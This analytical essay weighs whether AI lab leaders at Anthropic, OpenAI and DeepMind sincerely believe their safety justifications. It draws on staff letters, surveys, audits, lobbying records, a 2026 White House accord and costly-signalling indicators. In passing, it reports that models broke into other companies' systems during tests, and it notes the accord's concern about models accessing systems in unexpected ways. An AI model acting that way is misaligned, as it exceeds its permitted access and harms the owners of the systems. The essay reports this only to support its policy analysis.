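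Samuel Marks, who leads another of Anthropic's safety teams, wrote that commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors lead companies to keep building AI that they believe could cause human extinction. He was writing in a personal capacity and about developers in general.

A company that hurries because it fears careless rivals should slow down once those rivals are under control, but one that needs revenue would still have a reason to hurry. Only the fear of rivals belongs to the purest form of the necessity argument. A leader can connect revenue to that argument by saying that it pays for safety research, but Marks did not do so, and he did not say how much each reason contributes. Still, he is a senior employee with a stake in the company's reputation, and he has publicly acknowledged that the mission is only part of the explanation.

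Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). This may simply be because senior employees have better information. It also means that the people with the most power over the company's pace are the most worried about where it leads, yet they had not slowed it much until that autumn.

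In Anthropic's official reply, a spokesperson told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and supported a lawful way for the industry to pace releases together. Amodei went further, writing that "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and published his call to slow down within days. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) concluded that the two had never really disagreed about the facts. By then Coxon's posts had 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's had received. Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

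Amodei's essay was long and detailed, and more than a thousand lab employees had already asked for something similar in July, so one resignation may not have moved him to act.

### Letters that leaders signed and letters that they did not

The July statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Amodei, several of his co-founders, OpenAI's chief scientist and the head of safety at Google DeepMind. Nine months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI, had published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe. No leader of these three companies signed the earlier statement.

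The numbers of employees who signed come from Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) and, for July, from a copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*:

| Employer | October 2025, a ban | July 2026, tools for a joint slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 533 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 330 |
| Google DeepMind (all of Google in July) | 5 | 191 |

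The difference is very large, as the third step predicts. Staff supported slowing down when the proposal would bind everyone and their leaders had endorsed it, whereas a ban would have ended the work they had joined to do.

But the July request was much milder than the earlier statement, and by then AI had advanced a good deal and models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) found labs converging on the view that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that none of them could slow down alone. Staff may have reached that view at the same time as their leaders, or earlier. A better test would be a letter that asks one company to slow down by itself and that its chief executive has not signed.

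Of the 1,134 people on the July list when akrolsmir copied it, 267, almost a quarter, had signed anonymously, even though several of their own leaders had publicly made the same request. They may have had private reasons, but this suggests that many would hesitate to sign something their leaders opposed. Most staff did not sign at all. Anthropic had more than 2,500 employees, so its 533 signatories were at most about a fifth of its staff.

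Employees sometimes organise against their leaders' wishes. Early in 2026, hundreds of people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging limits on military AI while their employers were reportedly negotiating for work Anthropic had refused. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* quotes their claim that officials were trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". DeepMind staff have protested in similar ways. These employees recognised the pressure to race and tried to escape it by making their position known across companies. But their protests were about who may use a model and for what, and did not address the pace of development.

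### Who answers, and who is left to ask

A good survey would be better evidence than letters, because staff could disagree with their employers in private. There seems to be no published survey of frontier lab staff with a known response rate.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from labs and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that automation would lead to explosive growth. Lab researchers may have seen better evidence, but people who expect explosive growth are also more likely to join a lab. The 25 were not a random sample, so we cannot use their answers to estimate what share of any company's staff agrees with its strategy.

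In a larger 2022 poll of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, which Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Only about 17% of those contacted replied, and most respondents did not work at these companies.

Such a low response rate would be a serious problem for a survey about company strategy. Suppose 17% of a lab's staff answered, and 60% of those supported the strategy. Support among all staff could be anywhere from 10%, if everyone who didn't answer was opposed, to 93%, if they were all in favour. It is probably not near either extreme, but committed and disillusioned employees both have stronger reasons to answer than those who are busy and unsure.

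AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, has opened an anonymous survey to employees of six frontier developers, including these three labs. AIWI promises to verify that respondents work there, to publish a report, and not to rank the companies. The promise not to rank them should make employees more candid, but it may prevent readers from comparing Anthropic's staff with OpenAI's.

Even a perfect survey of staff would reach only the people who had stayed. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees, of whom 300 doubt its strategy. If 30% of the doubters and 10% of the others leave each year, doubters will fall from 30% of the original group to 17% of those who remain after three years, without anyone changing their mind. If the lab replaces those who leave with applicants who like the strategy, the share falls further. Leaders may then take the growing agreement as a sign that they were right.

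Those who leave and speak publicly are no more representative. A researcher who leaves happily for a better-paid job has no reason to write a public warning, and one who resigns in protest may be more alarmed than colleagues who quietly shared the same doubts. Agreements not to criticise the company also keep some people silent. Anthropic and DeepMind have both used them with some staff, and until May 2024 OpenAI could threaten to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign one.

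Equity can influence both current and former staff, because current staff and those who left but kept their shares lose money if they damage confidence in the company. Coxon could say that he had nothing to gain from Anthropic's valuation, but he still owned stock in OpenAI.

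## Audits of conduct: promises, safety spending and lobbying

Unlike most employees, outside auditors can judge several companies by the same standard and lose nothing if a company does badly. However, most of their information comes from the companies themselves.

### The 2023 promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to publish what the models can and cannot do, and to guard the models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept these promises.

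In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies. Two of them scored every company independently. They agreed on 76% of the scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The scorers initially disagreed on a quarter of the answers, and the top three companies are only one question apart, so their ranking means little.

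The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. Their average was either 17% or 23%, depending on whether Palantir got zero, as in Wang and colleagues' summary, or full marks, as in their detailed results.

The study's main weakness is that companies earned points only for evidence they had published themselves. The researchers ignored press reports, leaks and anything later than December 2024. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would have scored zero. Companies also averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that generated neither got full marks. Nobody had scored the companies before they signed, so the results can't show whether the promises changed anything.

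### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more kinds of conduct. For the July edition, the institute's staff used 37 indicators in six areas to collect evidence on nine companies, up to 3 June. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies in the areas they knew best.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
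|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall** | C+ | C | C |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B- | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- |

Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. All three leading labs got their best grade for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Existential safety is also the area closest to the labs' founding missions.

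Like the White House study, the index partly rewards disclosure. The Future of Life Institute says it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume official reports are truthful. Two of the index's ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. The second measures agreement with the institute more than openness. Reviewers could weigh the indicators as they liked and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much this affected the grades.

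Some of the survey answers are still useful because companies admitted things that reflected badly on them. OpenAI, for instance, said that many of its own staff were already using its model before outsiders finished testing it for safety.

The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this to mean that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it. One reviewer blamed Anthropic for undermining such promises "across the board". That is a little unfair, because OpenAI gave itself room to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic rewrote its own policy. Anthropic hopes that rivals will copy its precautions, but its rewrite moved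 towards OpenAI's looser rule.

The reviewers thought reassuring public statements by the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct or lobbying. They did not criticize Anthropic for this. Google's ownership of DeepMind may explain some of the gap there, since Demis Hassabis spoke for the lab while Google decided what to lobby for.

### Safety's share of staff and computing power

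Leaders often argue that commercial success pays for safety research. Outsiders could check this if they knew how much of a lab's staff and computing power goes to safety, but they have almost no figures.

The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Of the five that returned the survey, only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta listed their teams but not their sizes. In November 2026, Anthropic moved roughly 5% of its workforce to safety work, a figure that excludes staff who were already doing it.

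There also seems to be no outside estimate of what share of its computing power any of the three labs uses for safety. Epoch AI's breakdown of Anthropic's spending combines all research computing, and the 5% in Gan's model of the race is an assumption.

Even an official figure would be hard to interpret. Some safety research also improves the product, so a company could increase its reported safety budget by relabeling existing work. The institute tried to address this in its survey by asking companies to separate work on the safety of current products from longer-term research.

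In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, called Superalignment, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people, and said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned and OpenAI dissolved it. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for computing power and had never given it close to 20%.

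Those people were anonymous, and some may have been unhappy with the company. But Leike said under his own name that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

The promise was also smaller and vaguer than it sounded. It covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so if the company's total later grew tenfold, the same amount would be only 2% of it. OpenAI did not say how much the team would get each year, so it could have claimed to be on schedule while giving the team very little at first. OpenAI could also say that other teams continued the research, but the team it had promised the computing power to no longer existed after less than a year.

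This episode weakens an important part of the necessity argument. If a lab has to sell products to pay for safety research, more computing power for the company should mean more for its safety researchers. According to Fortune's sources, OpenAI had the chips but used them for other things. Raising more money would not have got the safety researchers their computing power unless OpenAI's leaders had also changed their priorities.

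OpenAI ranked first in the study by Wang and colleagues, which covers the same period. The study did not assess the 20% promise, which was not one of the White House commitments, and the researchers could not have used Fortune's report anyway.

However, a low safety budget doesn't prove bad faith. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that AI companies will tend to underfund safety research because it has large upfront costs and much of the benefit goes to others. A lab that discovers a better way to control its models pays the full cost of the research, but its rivals can use the method free once it is published. Even a sincere leader may therefore spend less than would be best for everyone. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and thinks insurers could help correct this, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but the economic reasoning is standard.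 It also suggests that paying for research that rivals can use is better evidence of a lab's motives than paying for safety features that only its own customers get.

### OpenAI's mission in its tax filings

OpenAI's nonprofit has to describe its mission in its annual tax filing. Simon Willison's comparison shows the main changes:

| Filing for | What changed |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI wants to help the world build safe AI, share its plans openly and be free of any need for financial return |
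| 2018 | It drops the promise to share its plans |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | It will develop and deploy safe AI itself, rather than help the world to build it |
| 2022 | It adds the word "safely" |
| 2024 | It cuts the text to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, without safety or financial return |

The last change proves very little, though it looks damning. The one sentence that remained is almost the same as the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which Felstead quotes, so OpenAI may simply have made its tax form match. In the Charter, though, OpenAI goes on to say that it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI", and the tax form has no such sentence.

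The deletion of "safely" is weak evidence that OpenAI cared less about safety, because adding the word had not coincided with more caution. OpenAI added it to its filing for 2022, the year it released ChatGPT and set off the race that its Charter had warned against.

The wording also tends to change long after the thinking behind it. OpenAI kept its promise of openness in the filings for 2016 and 2017, although Sutskever had already told his co-founders that the openness need not last. It kept the outdated line about financial return until the filing for 2024. An edit is more informative when it precedes a decision it makes easier or removes a duty that someone could have enforced, but none of these phrases required OpenAI to do anything specific.

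### Lobbying

A company's position on a particular bill is better evidence, because a bill has definite costs. Three state bills can be compared. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and would have made them liable for some disasters. The governor vetoed it in 2024. California's SB 53, which became law a year later, mainly requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents. Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, adds independent audits.

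The positions below come from the Future of Life Institute. The last column covers proposals for preemption, in which a federal law would override state laws.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | SB 315 | Preemption, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic** | Had concerns, then gave cautious support | Endorsed | Endorsed | Opposed |
| **OpenAI** | Opposed | Disputed | Endorsed | Supported |
| **Google** | Opposed | Opposed through a trade group | Opposed through a trade group | Wanted federal leadership |
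| **Meta** | Opposed | No public position | Opposed through a trade group | Supported |

The institute's evidence sheet lists no public position for OpenAI on SB 53, but its reviewers say the company opposed the bill. OpenAI had written to California's governor urging the state to align with federal and global rules instead of adding its own. The letter came close to opposing the bill but let the company avoid saying so. Google and Meta can similarly benefit from trade groups' lobbying without putting their own names to it.

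Political funding is more lopsided than the policy positions. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards and planned to back 30 to 50 candidates from both parties. Greg Brockman of OpenAI co-founded Leading the Future, a super PAC, with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Super PACs can spend unlimited sums on elections, and this one had raised more than $125 million and spent almost $16 million by the spring of 2026. It opposes what it calls "burdensome regulation", including safety tests before release and liability rules. OpenAI says it does not directly fund any super PAC, so Leading the Future is part of Brockman's record more than the company's.

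Brockman's record is hard to reconcile with the call for shared limits on AI that he and Sam Altman made in November 2026. He may have changed his mind, as Dario Amodei says he did. If so, we should expect Leading the Future to stop opposing candidates who want safety tests, or Brockman to leave the group.

A leader risks little by supporting regulation in general, because the details are unsettled, the rule may never pass, and the leader looks responsible in the meantime. Supporting a bill that would soon bind the leader's own company is riskier because it might pass. In 2023, for example, Altman urged the US Senate to adopt federal licensing and outside audits. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, partly because of its outside evaluations, and in 2025 Altman told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. A preference for national rules could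 explain OpenAI's opposition to a state bill, but not Altman's opposition to federal approval.

Even support for a binding rule can be explained by self-interest. Arthur Mensch, who runs Mistral, says some large companies exaggerate existential risk to win rules that would lock out smaller competitors. His own company has much to lose from such rules, but a fixed compliance cost does fall more heavily on smaller companies. If complying with a law cost $10 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $500 million would spend 2% of it on compliance. Anthropic would spend about 0.015%, based on its revenue rate in the third quarter of 2026.

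This objection works better against some rules than others. The main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, so the law spares most start-ups. Anthropic's defenders face a larger problem, which is that the company already published safety rules when it endorsed SB 53, so the law required little new from it and more from rivals that published less. Anthropic's support for SB 1047 is somewhat better evidence in its favour, since that bill carried liability, but the company gave it only after lawmakers had softened the bill, partly at its request. OpenAI's endorsement of audits in Illinois also counts in OpenAI's favour, although the reviewers note that it had reversed its position on legislation there within a month.

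The index's evidence predates the federal proposals of late 2026. By December the leaders of all three labs had asked for some form of shared limit or outside check. Amodei made the most demanding request, for legal power to block training runs. These requests are still statements of principle. The companies' fourth-quarter federal lobbying reports are due on 20 January 2027 and will list the bills they lobbied on. The companies do not have to disclose which side they took, so the reports will be most useful alongside public letters and any amendments the companies request.

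### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. The controls are voluntary, and CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* quotes a description of them as "morally binding".

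The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. The right-hand column shows what an outsider could learn from each.

| Deadline | Commitment | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Very little, since the leading labs already have safety teams |
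| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who it is, if the company says |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls | How specific the plan is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance | Whether it met, though the promise is only to "aim" for this |

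These promises are more precise than those of 2023, at least about dates. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be specific, suit each company's role and allow the public to check them. The accord is partly specific. It does worse at suiting each company's role, because Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, has the same duties as companies that mainly build models. On public checking, Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

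The audits are also narrow in scope. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". Such access is a serious danger, given the incidents of 2026, but an auditor could approve a company's controls without asking whether it was developing AI too fast.

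All six companies will probably have hired an auditor by 31 December. Hiring one is cheap, and because they all promised to do it, it puts none of them at a competitive disadvantage to the others. A company that cited its mission only as rhetoric would meet the deadline too, so only missing it would be evidence about a company's motives.

How much the auditors add will depend on the terms of their contracts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both told the Future of Life Institute that they have the final say over what their own model reports include about outside tests, and both have paid outside testers. METR, which tested a model for OpenAI, published its own account after the company had reviewed it, and said that OpenAI's edits had not changed its conclusions. An auditor who can inspect unreleased models and publish without permission would add substantially to this system, and much more than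 one who reports privately to the executives whose work is being checked, even if the private auditor did the job well.

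## Indicators that separate sincere from rhetorical justifications

Talking about a company's mission helps its leader hire researchers, reassure regulators and explain expensive decisions, whether or not the leader believes in it. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis all quickly endorsed Dario Amodei's call to slow down. The four men probably did not all have the same motive, but nobody could have told their motives apart by what they said.

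An observer learns about leaders' motives only from behaviour that is more common among sincere leaders than among those whose justifications are rhetorical. The wiki entry *Signaling* gives the blogger Yvain's definition of a signal as an action that is "more likely or less costly if the information is true".

### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists use the theory of costly signals to explain how governments can convince each other when each has a reason to bluff. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) divides the costs into four kinds by when the sender incurs them and whether they depend on what happens next. One example is an American nuclear base in an ally's country. The money spent building the base can't be recovered whatever happens, and the running costs continue for years.

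Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied the four kinds to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The last column gives one example of each from the report.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
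| Sunk | At once, whatever happens later | Building large facilities for testing AI |
| Installment | Later, whatever happens | Keeping account of how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible | At once, but it can recover the cost by doing as it promised | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

Tying one's hands with a promise works only if breaking it hurts whoever made it. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly after it replaced its promise to pause, so withdrawing such a promise evidently does a company little harm. Installments have a different weakness, which Quek points out, in that the sender may stop making them. Anthropic, for example, delayed training its next model but can end the delay whenever it likes. The delay was mainly to secure its models' weights and improve alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for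 AI guardrails in new essay*.

In Quek's experiments, all types of expensive signals were more credible than free ones, but cheap signals were no more credible than free ones unless the cost was reducible. He measured what audiences believed, not whether their beliefs were correct. A leader who only wants to appear sincere could conclude from his results that a small sacrifice is usually not worth the money.

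### The dispute at OpenAI

*Decoding Intentions* compares OpenAI's decision to publish a description of GPT-4's risks alongside the model with Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022. Imbrie and his co-authors counted Anthropic's delay as an installment cost because the company accepted losing future revenue. They also criticised the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" it may have started, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Helen Toner, one of the co-authors, was on OpenAI's board at the time.

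Altman told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded Toner for the paper, which he thought put OpenAI at risk during a federal investigation. He added that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Al-Sibai cites the email from a New York Times report in *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. Toner defended the paper as an academic policy brief. She later accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her off the board, according to Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. Another director, Tasha McCauley, testified at the 2026 trial about a similar incident, in which Altman had misled a colleague about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed, according to *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

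People disagree about how much the paper mattered. Toner says the directors were already discussing whether to dismiss Altman. Gwern Branwen, in a comment reposted by Willison (2023), called the paper a pretext, because without Toner, Altman would have had a temporary majority and could have used it to appoint directors who agreed with him. But a chief executive under investigation might also object simply because one of his directors praised a competitor in print.

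On any of these readings, Altman treated a judgement about OpenAI's credibility as potentially harmful to the company. Credibility therefore has commercial value, and a leader whose justifications are rhetorical will make sacrifices for it if they are small enough.

The delay in releasing Claude is also a weaker signal than it looks, because Anthropic's leaders did not know what it would cost. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that some signals are unintentional and that companies may think about costs differently from governments.

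### How much one act should change an observer's mind

Suppose an observer thinks a leader is equally likely to be sincere or rhetorical. The leader then does something that 60% of sincere leaders would do in the same position, but only 20% of rhetorical ones. Out of 100 leaders of each kind, 60 sincere and 20 rhetorical ones would act this way, so the probability that this leader is sincere rises to 60/80, or 75%. If 95% of both kinds would issue a mission statement, issuing one leaves the probability at 95/190, or 50%.

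These numbers are illustrative, as are the others in this table:

| What the observer sees | Sincere leaders who would do this | Rhetorical leaders who would do this | Probability of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mission statement | 95% | 95% | 50% |
| The costly act | 60% | 20% | 75% |
| A chance to perform the costly act, which the leader declines | 40% | 80% | 33% |
| The costly act and an unrelated one that is just as informative | 36% | 4% | 90% |
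| The costly act and another that usually follows from it | 54% | 16% | 77% |

The last two rows differ because related acts are not separate pieces of evidence. In the final row, 90% of the sincere leaders who performed the first act also perform the second, but so do 80% of the rhetorical ones, so the second act adds little evidence. In November 2026 Anthropic announced a training delay, a waiting period and the transfer of staff to safety work. These probably came from one decision, so the right answer is much closer to 75% than to the 96% produced by counting them as three independent acts, each as informative as the first one in the table.

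### Sacrifices and conditions

A sincere leader should sometimes give up revenue or part of a lead for the mission. In April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page description of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, but did not release the model to the public. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that Anthropic thought the model's hacking abilities made a broad release irresponsible, and that it gave selected partners access so they could improve their defences first. The podcaster Rob Wiblin thought the decision was costly, because Anthropic's annual revenue rate had risen from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months, before anyone could buy the new model.

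*Against Credulous AI Hype*, an essay that quotes Wiblin, suggests that Anthropic may have been building excitement for Mythos before its share offering, when the model was not ready. *The Compute Confession* (Pouladian, 2026) argues that the company lacked the hardware to run the model for everyone. If either is right, Anthropic gave up revenue it could not yet have earned, and Mythos is a good counterexample to this indicator. The hype theory is less convincing than the hardware one, because many business customers would rather not hear that a supplier's product is dangerous.

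The Pentagon contract is a better test, since Anthropic already had the customer. But the threatened penalty was so unusual that Amodei may have doubted the government would impose it. CFR's *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* reports that the government had never publicly labelled any company a supply-chain risk under one of the laws it might have used. He no longer had that doubt by June 2026. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes a national security directive from that month ordering agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Anthropic was still in dispute with the government that autumn, and keeping to a refusal once the consequences are clear is better evidence of sincerity than the original refusal.

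A second indicator is a stopping condition that a company states in advance and follows when it is met. Carnegie Endowment (2024) calls these "if-then commitments" and notes that people can agree on them without agreeing on how soon the danger will arrive. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed versions by September 2024. The best counterexample is the promise in OpenAI's Charter to stop competing with a careful rival, because OpenAI can keep it without ever stopping as long as OpenAI alone decides whether a rival qualifies.

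Leaders who reason honestly from a mission should sometimes conclude that they must take the less profitable option. The test is whether their argument sometimes leads to that conclusion, not how much they give up, and observers can easily misapply it. In November 2023, after dismissing Altman, OpenAI's board offered Amodei the chief executive's job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, interprets this as the largest sacrifice Amodei could have made to signal his credibility.

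Under the necessity argument, it seems Amodei should have accepted the merger with OpenAI, because it would have removed a competitor from the race and put someone who worried about safety in charge of the leading lab. He may have had good reasons to refuse, since OpenAI's staff were in revolt and he already ran another company. Even so, an observer has to work out which choice would better serve the mission before counting a refusal as loyalty to it.

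### Consistency, oversight and dissent

Leaders who believe their reasons have less need to give staff, investors and regulators different ones. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, testified in 2026 that Altman was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). If she is right, he told at least one of those people something he did not believe. Such contradictions count against a leader's sincerity, but consistency is only weak evidence for it, because a disciplined leader can tell everyone the same insincere story. Honest leaders will also vary their emphasis, naturally talking more about revenue to investors and more about research to staff.

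A leader can also give power to people who are able to say no. OpenAI is again the best counterexample, because its nonprofit board could dismiss the chief executive but knew little about what he was doing. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports Toner's testimony that the directors learned of the launch from social media. McCauley had been "cautiously optimistic" about the nonprofit structure when she joined the board, but she told the court that by 2023 the directors doubted they could trust what Altman told them, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

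Hetzner quotes a 2024 article in which the two women concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They had lost a bitter fight with Altman, so they were not neutral. But DeepMind's founders, who fought their owner rather than their chief executive, had a similar experience.

The sixth indicator is support for rules that bind the leader's own company, and Amodei has called for steadily stricter ones. He first argued that legislators should start with transparency. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objected that this made little sense if, as he believed, very powerful AI was only a year or two away. In June 2026, Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that his own industry was moving far faster than politics. Anthropic called for binding audits that month, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads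 like a Cold War playbook*. By November, he wanted the power to block training runs written into law and any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas.

Someone trying to look responsible with as little sacrifice as possible would probably do the opposite. The reason for caution is that Altman asked for federal licensing while it was a distant prospect and later opposed it.

The seventh indicator is whether staff can disagree in public and leave without punishment. Jacob Hilton wrote in 2024 that he signed OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company only to keep his vested shares. Daniel Kokotajlo gave up his shares to avoid signing. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity and that the clause embarrassed him. In April 2025 a group of former employees asked to submit arguments against the company in Musk's lawsuit. One of them, Markov, told Fortune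 (2025) that he stood "to lose a lot of money" if Musk won, because much of his savings was in OpenAI shares.

Kokotajlo and Markov accepted a risk or a loss to say what they thought, which is good evidence of their own sincerity. Leaders who tolerate dissent are much harder to judge, because the dissent may change nothing or even help them. Trent counts Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger's estimate of the extinction risk among the events that make up the company's "product". That is unfair to Coxon, who left before any of his Anthropic shares vested. But a company known for worrying about AI loses less than its rivals would when its staff say they are worried.

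Reasons that leaders recorded before a decision are more trustworthy than reasons they gave afterwards. Amodei says he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he had a company to defend, so he probably did not invent his fears to sell Claude. But fearing AI is different from believing that one has to build it. Ilya Sutskever's 2017 emails on computing power come closer to the necessity argument, but they are also the best counterexample to this indicator, because the founders drew whichever conclusion about ownership suited them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI until 2024, did not accept even the first step of the necessity argument, testifying that computing power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", The Mendocino Voice reports.

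### The three companies compared

| Indicator | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue or lead given up | Mixed: Hassabis turned down a higher offer from Facebook, but there is no known equivalent since the merger | Mixed: it paused its largest training runs in September 2026, perhaps because of its own incident | Yes on who may use its models; only modestly on pace |
| Stopping conditions kept when they bind | Unknown: no public case of one binding, and it has weakened its promise to pause | Unknown: the Charter's promise to stop competing has never visibly applied | Mixed: it turned on costly protections in 2025 but replaced its promise to pause in 2026 |
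| Argument sometimes favours the less profitable option | Mixed: the founders considered a nonprofit, then Hassabis defended the merger | Mixed: it capped investors' returns in 2019 and removed the cap in 2025 | Mixed: on military use, but hardly ever on staying at the frontier |
| Same account to everyone | Mixed: Hassabis told staff about AGI and his biographer about "wartime" | Mostly no: the founders' private reasons for openness differed from their public ones | Mixed: similar warnings to the public and investors in 2026, but a very different pitch in 2023 |
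| Power for people who can say no | No: the founders asked for it and Google refused | Mixed: the nonprofit has formal control, but Altman was back within days | Mixed: the trust can elect most directors, but left a seat empty for about five months |
| Support for rules that bind the company | Mixed: Hassabis wants a standards body, while Google opposed state bills through a trade group | Mixed: it opposed SB 1047 and endorsed audits in Illinois | Mostly yes, though it had SB 1047 softened before supporting it |
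| Freedom to dissent and leave | Mostly no: contracts bar researchers for life from disparaging the company, which is reviewing the clause | Mixed: it dropped its threat to staff equity after the threat became public | Mixed: senior staff dissent openly, but some severance agreements once barred criticism |
| Reasons recorded before the decision | Mixed: the founders sought outside control before the sale; unknown for the merger | Mixed: yes for needing capital, no for the structure | Unknown: no court has released its founders' emails |

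Anthropic has the best record in the table, mostly because it refused the Pentagon and supported legislation. Several rows describe the same few decisions, so adding them up would be a mistake. DeepMind's column is partly about Google. Hassabis may have wanted to pass more of these tests than Google allowed, and outsiders can't see what he argued for in private.

### What can go wrong with the indicators

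*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) lists several difficulties with signals of good intent, including how easily a company could fake one and how its meaning might change once companies have an incentive to send it. Anthropic's race to the top is an example of the second problem. If it succeeds, companies will benefit from being careful, so even leaders whose justifications are only rhetorical will be careful. That would be very good for safety, but careful behaviour would then reveal little about a leader's motives.

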